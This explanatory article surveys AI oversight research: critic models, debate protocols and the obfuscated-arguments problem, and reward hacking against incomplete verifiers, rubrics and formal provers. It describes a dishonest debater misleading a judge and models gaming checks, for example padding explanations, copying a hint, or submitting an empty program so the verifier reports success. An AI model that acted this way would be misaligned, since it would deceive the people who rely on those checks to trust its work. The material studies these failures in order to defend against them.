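How easily a judge can confirm a flaw depends on the objection. One program encrypted a message but threw away the authentication tag. CriticGPT wrote that the receiver would then be unable to verify the message. A judge can test this by changing one byte of the encrypted message and seeing whether the program decrypts it without raising an error. CriticGPT also wrote that the program imported its encryption library under the wrong name. To check this, a judge would have to know the library or look it up. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this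 program is invented, but they don't say which.

A judge can also invent a false counterexample. In some of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic correctly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it because of a counterexample of its own. The judge had often made an arithmetic mistake while working through the example. Its instructions to be sceptical and to work through a case step by step may have encouraged this. Running the program on the counterexample would have exposed the mistake.

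Even a genuine witness can mislead if the standard behind it is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found such cases in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. One task calls for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the task's test wrongly requires nine. A critic can truthfully report that a correct program fails the test, and the judge can confirm the failure by running the test.

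### Flaws that take expertise to weigh

A judge who confirms that a criticism is true must still decide whether it is a good reason to reject the output. CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function also included the complaint that it opened files only for reading. That was true, but the user had not asked to write to files, and McAleese and colleagues say the review overstated how serious its other complaints were. They also found that raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on which of two critiques was better overall.

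| Claimed flaw | Witness | What the judge still has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function opens files outside "/safedir" | A path to such a file | Nothing more |
| The answer violates a 3-SAT condition | The condition | Nothing more |
| The summary leaves out that the setting is a video game | A phrase in the story | Whether the omission matters |
| The tag comparison leaks timing | Response times for two wrong tags | What an attacker could do with the difference |

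A critic can sometimes make up for what the judge doesn't know by giving a stronger demonstration of the flaw. For the tag comparison in Keyczar, it could use the timing leak to forge a message that the server accepts. Any server owner knows that this must not happen, even without understanding how the attack works. But such a demonstration isn't always available. Yardley had no attack to show when he objected to Lawson's repair.

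Some questions can't be settled by any test, so people can only weigh the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. Experts rated each critique on several scales from 0 to 1. *Correctness* is the share of the critique's claims that are true. *Centrality* measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and *strength* measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying strength by centrality estimates how much the critique damages the position as a whole.

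One position is a defense of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Part of the defense is that people can vote honestly without thinking about strategy. In the critique's example, a voter likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so that B does not beat A. Four raters agreed that the flaw was real but did limited damage, scoring the critique between 0.96 and 1.00 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall. A judge who knew little about voting systems could follow the example but might think that it refuted the whole position.

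Experts don't always agree on how much a true point matters. Another position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. All four raters agreed that the critique attacked something essential to the position, but their overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether the position already took this loss of choice into account. Raters spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings of a test set of 52 critiques, and most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The disagreement about residential districts was one of three that remained large.

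Models were somewhat worse than the experts at rating critiques. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted average of the scales. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.208. Letting models reason at length before answering made little consistent difference. Newer models may do better, but high agreement would be hard to interpret because the researchers wrote many of the strong critiques themselves, and a model could score well partly by recognising their style.

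One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes was in rating a critique of an argument that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Opus 4 rated it 0.9 overall, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

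Opus 4 had the whole argument and needed no further facts, but it still accepted the false objection. A simpler case might have helped. A judge can see without any philosophy that "Aunt Dahlia believes that the moon is made of cheese" makes no claim about what the moon is made of. It is much harder to think of a case that would show the raters how much weight to give a person's choice of home against equality between districts.

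## Accepting an answer because no critic has refuted it

A judge who has confirmed a serious flaw can reject the output without checking further. If the critic finds nothing, the output may be good, or the critic may have missed a flaw. The judge can be more confident that the output is good if the critic usually exposes flaws when they exist.

### What silence is worth

Suppose half of a strong model's answers are flawed, the critic exposes 80% of the flawed ones, and the judge never upholds a false criticism. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts all 50 good ones and the 10 flawed ones the critic misses, so 10 of the 60 accepted answers, or 17%, are flawed. If the critic exposes only 30% of the flawed answers, it misses 35, and 41% of the 85 accepted answers are flawed.

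In general, if a share f of the answers are flawed and the critic exposes a share d of those, then

P(flawed | critic finds nothing) = f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f).

| Share of answers flawed | Flawed after silence, if the critic exposes 80% | Flawed after silence, if the critic exposes 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 41% |
| 80% | 44% | 74% |

On harder tasks, the model tends to make more mistakes and the critic tends to find a smaller share of them. A judge who has learned on easy tasks to trust answers the critic doesn't refute could be badly misled on hard ones.

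The judge also rarely knows d, the share of flaws the critic exposes. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many a critic finds, as they did with CriticGPT, but the critic may do worse on flaws that nobody planted. A second critic helps if it catches flaws the first one missed. If two critics each expose 80% of flaws independently, together they miss 4% of flaws. When half of all answers are flawed, this leaves about 4% of accepted answers flawed. If both critics miss the same flaws, that figure stays at 17%, the same as with one critic.

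### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro and colleagues built a benchmark that judges answers by whether they survive criticism. They designed it for the post-comprehension regime, in which people may lack hard questions with verified answers, and may also be unable to assess a whole answer or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

Evaluation may still be possible in a witness-admitting domain, where every wrong answer has a witness (evidence of the error) that a judge can check by reading a short excerpt. Questions of taste have no such witnesses, but in mathematics the witness could be a counterexample to a lemma or an error in one line of algebra.

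A critic can make three kinds of claim:

- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error.
- **Obscurity:** the answer skips or blurs important steps, so the judge cannot check it within the time or computation allowed.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question itself is faulty, for example because it has two readings with different answers.

An answer is "critique-resilient" if the critics produce no valid claim of incorrectness or obscurity. Obscurity claims help a weak judge because they stop a model from winning with an answer that nobody can follow. The status depends on the particular critics, the verifier and its budget, and a better critic could overturn it.

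In the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and solved them. The other models could criticise the author's solution, and a single upheld criticism removed the question. The seven other models then tried to answer each remaining question, and its author either accepted or criticised each answer. The two models could debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and then the uninvolved models voted on it. If the voting models disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

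The models answered in 1,819 of the 1,897 cases that remained after screening, and the authors criticised 618 of those answers. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 of the criticisms and unanimously rejected ten, so people had to settle only a few dozen.

Of the 1,226 answers that counted as critique-resilient, 1,201 (98%) did so because the model that wrote the question raised no objection. The judges had nothing to check in these cases.

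The resulting ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their scores in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). But a ranking can be right even if many individual acceptances are wrong, as long as the mistakes don't favour particular models. Those mistakes still matter to someone deciding whether to use a single answer.

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. All of them, including GPT-3.5, mostly agreed with the human verdicts, and the rankings hardly changed. GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly, using GPT-5.4 as a proxy for ground truth. The agreement is good evidence that a weak model can judge a specific claim of error. The stable rankings add little evidence, because humans had decided only about 2% of the outcomes.

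A skilled adjudicator can't help when the critic misses an error. To look for such errors, the researchers compared pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models.

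Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as critics improve. However, the comparison varies the model that answered the questions, not the one that criticised the answers. GPT-3.5 makes more mistakes, so more of them can go undetected. The method also cannot detect a mistake that both models made, because their answers would match.

They also found that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of each model's critiques, and they conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the F1 scores reported with these rates are almost exactly what one would get if nearly every critique counted had alleged an error. If so, the rates show that the models' objections were usually right, but not how many errors the models overlooked.

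An answer may go unrefuted because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake, and the recorded outcome is the same either way. For this reason, Marro and colleagues gave up the idea of scoring models separately for writing hard questions and for finding errors.

### Flaws that exist but that nobody can find

Even when every wrong answer has a witness, finding it may be impossible in practice. This is a problem for debate, an oversight method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each turn can narrow the dispute. In a debate about the "/safedir" function, the critic could claim that it opens files outside the folder, the defender could reply that it checks every path, and the critic could point to the line that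 compares only the first few letters. The judge then has to read only that line.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. They could not fix what they call the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They illustrate the problem with factoring.

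A calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation does not reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. Anyone can find the 7 by trying small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of RSA-2048, a number from cryptography with more than 600 digits. A computer can still quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime with a refined version of this test.

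Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but cannot tell which without learning roughly where a factor lies. The dishonest debater then divides whichever range the honest one disputes into ten more. After six rounds, there are a million possible final claims, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

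The honest debater can offer a proof that the test for primes is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, the same objection the honest debater made about the ten ranges. The judge sees two arguments, each with an opponent who claims there is a flaw but cannot point to it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. A competent critic would probably find any mistake in the proof, so d in the formula above is high and silence about the proof is good evidence that it is sound. For the ranges, d is close to zero, so silence about them is almost no evidence.

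On more ordinary questions, the judge may have no way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano believe they can construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument will soon rest on several false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

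Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano give partial examples, one of which had about 30 claims before it was half written out. The largest disagreement over its final claims was between near-certainty and 96%. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 74%, but at 96% each it is 29%. A judge who cannot tell 99% from 96% on a single claim therefore cannot tell whether to trust the whole argument.

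One analysis of debate concludes that a judge can rely on it only when a random search would find a flaw in the argument. This requires the argument to be short, or to have a conclusion that is wrong only if many of its claims are wrong.

### Writing out every step

One approach is to make the model write out all its work in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the work. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

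The method also covers matters of opinion. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because of its methods. The model estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to its estimate.

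However, the full record may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model's reasoning may be short, but a version that people could check might be as long as the training data.

Unpacking only the disputed steps would make the record much shorter. If the model's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each unpacks into 1,000 simpler ones, the full record has a million. Writing out the original steps and unpacking one of them takes only 2,000 steps. But the opponent has to identify which step to dispute. If it can tell only that one of the 1,000 is wrong, the model has to unpack them all.

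People judge the disputed steps during training, but once the model is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting its output as long as the opponent points out no flaw. The judge then depends on training having produced an opponent that finds flaws.

### Doubting an answer without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol in which an opponent can cast doubt on an argument without locating the error. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few claims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The prover then picks a claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two sides repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one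 that a person can judge. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and loses points if it was wrong.

Take the ten ranges again, and suppose that exactly one of them contains a factor. The estimator doesn't know which, so it treats all ten as equally likely. Each claim that a range has no factor gets a probability of 90%, while the chance that all ten claims are true is zero. That fits the estimator's view that the number is not prime. The prover now has to find a probability that is wrong in a direction it can predict. If it picks a range at random, and the score depends on whether that range really contains a factor, it gets:

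| Prover's view of the 90% | If the range has no factor (90% of cases) | If the range has a factor (10% of cases) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

The prover can do better only if it knows something about where the factor is. It has to find an error in the estimates, whereas the honest side in an ordinary debate has to find the flaw in the argument. The estimator therefore wins if neither side can find anything.

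Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this protocol. An honest prover that can answer all the claims in its argument correctly earns a minimum average score against any estimator, provided the argument is "stable". A dishonest prover faces a limit. For every prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and ensures that

average score ≤ P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

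where d is the number of times the argument can be broken down, ρ measures how unstable the argument is, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. The honest prover's minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1). If η is small enough, a prover that often gives wrong answers therefore scores less than one that gives right answers.

This result is elegant but far from a working method. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any single one may be wrong. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, and ten claims contribute a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. More importantly, the proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run that procedure on hard questions. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the paper leaves it to others to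 test whether training would find one.

The honest prover's guarantee depends on the argument being stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the authors later found and corrected.

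Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug report that it works, and we conclude that most studies support it. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims is less stable. If one claim chosen at random is false, each claim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion still fails, so ρ is 10.

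Stability protects a true answer from a dishonest estimator. If an argument needs all its claims, the estimator can deny the conclusion by slightly lowering the probability of each claim, and the penalty for such small errors is low. Stability also affects how much training is needed, because the number of debates before the scores become informative grows with ρ^d. With d = 5, ρ^d is about 1,000 for the drug argument and 100,000 for the one with ten essential claims.

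If the prover knows only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer. This false rejection doesn't weaken the limit on dishonest provers. The problem clearly affects mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. For a program, the prover might supply many tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

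### A flaw that nobody has thought of

In the factoring example, both sides knew what a flaw would look like and a test had shown that there was one, so only its location was unknown. But if neither side in a debate about the tag comparison in Keyczar had heard of timing attacks, neither would have any particular reason to doubt the code.

| Output | What the critic or estimator knows | Likely result |
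| --- | --- | --- |
| The "/safedir" function | The property and where the function violates it | The critic shows a witness, and the judge rejects the function |
| The claim that RSA-2048 is prime | What would refute it, and that a factor exists, but not where | Ordinary debate may accept the claim, but an estimator can give it a low probability |
| The Keyczar line, if nobody knows about timing attacks | Nothing about the property | The judge accepts the line under any of these protocols |

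A critic who knows what to check can still help a judge who doesn't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gave himself enormous power with a few key phrases, and the legislators who voted for the laws did not realise it. The post proposes involving an equally skilled legal opponent, who could point to the phrases and explain what they would allow. If the opponent also missed their effect, the law would still pass.

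The proofs do not close this gap, because they define a right answer in terms of human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate aims to reach the verdict that people would reach if they checked every step. People who had never heard of timing attacks might approve every step of an argument that the Keyczar line is secure. The protocol would then reproduce their mistake with much less work. Both papers on these protocols acknowledge that human judgement may be flawed, and the later one lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

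An estimator could try to allow for unknown flaws. If it had learned that code of this kind often has a hole nobody foresaw, it might give the claim "this function is secure" a probability of only 80%. But a judge who doesn't know about timing either will rule the function secure. A prover that called the 80% too low would then gain 0.2 points, and over many such debates, training would teach the estimator to stop allowing for unknown flaws. To prevent that, some verdicts would have to come from people who had learned of such flaws, for example after an attack.

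Marro and colleagues point out that later critics may refute answers that survive today's critics, and that researchers can rerun the same questions with stronger critics. This works well for a benchmark, because researchers can correct a ranking at any time. It helps less once someone has put a program on a public server, because an attacker may be the first to think of the property that the critics missed.

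## Optimising outputs against an incomplete check

A check that occasionally misses a fault may be good enough for grading a few outputs. It can become much less reliable when a developer uses it to select outputs or to train the model that produces them, because both methods favour whatever passes, including outputs that pass by mistake.

### One wrong output in eleven

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are correct and pass the check, 1% are wrong and pass, and the check rejects the other 89%. Someone who uses the check to estimate how often the model is right gets 11% instead of 10%, which is a small error. But if a developer generates outputs until one passes and uses it, that output has a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of being wrong, however many attempts the developer allows. On a harder task, only 0.1% of outputs might be correct and pass, while 1% are still wrong and pass. Ten in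 eleven accepted outputs would then be wrong.

Training can also change the proportions. It makes accepted outputs more likely and rewards right and wrong ones alike. If both kinds became more likely at the same rate, one accepted output in eleven would still be wrong at the end. But the wrong kind may be easier to learn, for example because one trick works on every task. As an illustration, let each round of training multiply the weight of correct outputs by 1.2 and the weight of wrong outputs that pass by 1.5, while the weight of rejected outputs stays the same:

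| Rounds of training | Outputs that pass | Outputs that are correct | Wrong share of those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 27% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 57% | 30% | 48% |
| 15 | 87% | 23% | 74% |
| 20 | 98% | 10% | 90% |

After the first ten rounds of training, the model is right three times as often as before. Over the next ten, the pass rate keeps rising while correctness falls back to where it started. A developer who sees only the pass rate has no reason to stop training. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while performance on the intended task gets worse.

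### A verifier that reads two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, fine-tunes a language model on rewards from an automatic check, which may compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests.

Let p be the probability that an output passes and q the share of passing outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). During training it changes at the rate

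(1 − q)p′ − pq′,

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. The first part is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss as passing outputs shift towards wrong ones. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues analyse, which moves in infinitely small steps, the reward p never falls. Reward hacking therefore occurs if at some point

pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

For example, suppose half of all outputs pass and a fifth of those are wrong. If the pass rate rises by one percentage point, correctness still falls when the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises by more than 1.6 points.

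A second result describes when the wrong share grows. For each kind of output, there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that kind more likely fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct outputs, s_H for wrong outputs that pass and s_N for rejected outputs. The wrong share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrong passing outputs over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Wrong outputs can therefore spread faster if they already pass often.

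Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. If the verifier gives identical verdicts in two cases, training proceeds the same way and leaves the same record, even if every accepted output is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. No amount of data from this verifier can therefore tell the two cases apart. The proof allows any division of outputs into right and wrong that fits the verdicts. It doesn't rule out someone recognising a mistake by reading an output, but that person would be using knowledge the verifier lacks.

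In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed and 40% answers that failed. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

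Moya and colleagues then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their correction pushes the model away from the wrong answers that the audits find, but leaves out any part of that push that would change how fast the pass rate rises. The probability that wrong answers lose therefore goes to correct answers that also pass. The model reached 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

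Partial audits probably worked so well because copying the hint is a single habit, so correcting it on some prompts also corrects it on others. Moya and colleagues' guarantee is more demanding because it requires the audits to cover every wrong answer the model might give that passes the check.

### Loose tests that did little harm

The digit task made a wrong answer unusually easy to learn. A model may be less likely to exploit the gaps in ordinary test suites. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered study whose main analyses were fixed before the data existed.

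Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this five times. One copy was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate, stricter set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies did almost equally well on new tasks. The copy trained on the stricter tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a difference below 1.5 points as negligible.

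This null result puts a limit on the damage. Wrong programs that passed the loose tests did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang's explanation is that training rewarded existing errors without teaching the model a new way to exploit the tests. Still, of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, about 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults or differences in the tests.

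An incomplete check therefore doesn't always corrupt training. But Zhang's models were small and the tasks were short, and in Rajan's audit a stronger model got wrong patches past the same tests more than twice as often as a weaker one. A developer who relied on the loose tests would also have overestimated the model's ability, even though the training did no measurable harm.

Zhang could predict before training which tasks would reward wrong programs. For each task, the untrained model wrote 16 programs, and Zhang counted those that passed the loose tests but failed the strict ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward that later went to wrong programs on each task. If stricter tests exist, this method takes little compute and can be used to decide which tests to repair first.

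### Rubrics that reward saying more

A model trained against a rubric can gain undeserved reward when the grader credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or when the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

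The measure of grading mistakes was the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

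A better grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After training with the stronger grader on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics. When it judged without them, it preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without the rubrics:

| Quality | Change after training |
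| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, even when a rubric includes a critical criterion, a model can learn to miss it and recover the lost reward on easier ones.

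The panel's judgements without rubrics could also be wrong. On a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the score of the model trained with the stronger grader kept rising as training went on. But about three-quarters of that benchmark's weight also rewards the presence of content, so it may miss the same problems.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by using a task where a program can calculate the true score. The task is to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action by naming the features of the situation that settled the decision. The true score rewards relevant features and penalises irrelevant ones. An incomplete check tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so it does not penalise extra features.

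A model trained on the incomplete check learned to pad its explanations. One from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. The trained model scored 0.940 out of 1 on the check, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two models trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905. Training on the incomplete check also lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, by varying amounts.

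Another faulty check looked only at whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every output passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random grading errors made the training less effective without encouraging any particular fault. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model tends to exploit a check that overrates something the model can easily do more of. That may also explain the difference between the digit task and the loose tests, since copying a hint works on every prompt, while a mistaken program for one task rarely helps with the next.

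### A proof with nothing left to prove

Even a formal verifier, which covers every input, can be an incomplete check if the model can change what the verifier has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model had to add the missing proof steps to a program that removes odd numbers from a list. On its third attempt, the model submitted an essentially empty program, and the verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove. A separate audit compared the submission with the original task, found the program and its specification missing, and gave a negative score. On its next attempt, the model restored the program and completed a real proof.

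The audit has two parts. The first extracts the specification from the submission and requires it to match the original. The second looks for instructions that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Ma and colleagues set the rewards so that neither shortcut pays:

| Submission | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete proof with the task intact | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof with the task intact | 0 to 1 |
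| Accepted by the verifier, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains a new claim that the verifier accepts without proof | −2 or lower |

With this reward, the largest model's success rate at writing new programs with proofs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. These figures count only submissions that also passed the audit. Failed audits became rare during training.

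Comparing specifications works because the audit has the original. The search for forbidden instructions is less secure, since it can find only the kinds on its list. In one run, after being penalised for an unproved assumption, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The audit also takes the original specification as given, so it does not check for properties that the specification leaves out.

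### Where to spend scarce strong checks

A full test suite or an expert's review usually costs too much to apply to every output in a training run. Moya and colleagues audited a random sample. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead directs audits to the outputs that influence training most.

They use GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several responses to each task and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group average. Suppose there are 16 responses, and a cheating one passes the cheap check. In the version of GRPO that also scales by the spread of rewards, its influence on training is

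√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)),

where K is the size of the group and k is the number of responses that pass. If the cheating response is the only one that passes, this is 3.75. It falls to 0.97 if eight pass, 0.25 if 15 pass and zero if all 16 do. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first.

Developers also have to choose a reward for a cheating response that an audit catches. If it gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, a group of responses whose only passes were cheats ends up with equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues set the reward for a caught cheat as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. In their programming environment, a pass gets 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. This penalty makes the model less likely to cheat the same way again.

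About 24% of responses were cheating when audits of a third of the passes began. Auditing the groups with low pass rates first brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups in random order left 36–52% of responses cheating late in training, and auditing single responses at random left 46–56%. Auditing the groups with low pass rates first also needed about half as many strong checks.

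Random audits did work in the digit experiment, which used a different correction. In Li and colleagues' second environment, two methods that statistically corrected for random sampling also suppressed cheating, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than the model trained with targeted audits.

Targeting audits has a drawback for someone who wants to use the outputs. If all 16 responses in a group cheat, they would all pass the incomplete check, but the group would be audited last because it has no influence on training.

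A judge deciding whether to accept a particular output can rely on the cheap check in clear cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap check that scores each output between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of outputs scoring 0.8 are correct, for example, the best policy uses two thresholds. The judge accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the strong check.

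Suppose running the strong check counts as a loss of 1, a false acceptance as a loss of 10 and a false rejection as a loss of 4. If the cheap check's score w is the probability that an output is acceptable, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) for accepting the output and 4w for rejecting it. The judge should therefore accept outputs that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.25 and run the strong check on the rest. The cheap check saves more work if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

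Training can make a calibrated score misleading. In the digit experiment, half of the passing answers in the starting mixture were correct, but only about one in 45 was correct by the end of training. Kiyani and colleagues address this with a method that also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check and adjusts the thresholds based on the results. Whatever the quality of the weak check, the method keeps both kinds of error near chosen limits, within a margin that depends on the amount of data.

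### When there is no stronger check

All these methods assume that a better check exists. Moya and colleagues' audits reveal whether an answer is correct, Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong verifier, and Kiyani and colleagues treat the strong check's verdict as the final standard. In practice, the better check is often a stronger model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one to measure how much the training grader overrates a model, but cautions that the stronger model's verdicts are not ground truth.

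In experiments, researchers can identify when a model starts to exploit a fault in a check by creating the fault themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a grader a known bias. A judge who doesn't know what the check omits can't use this method.

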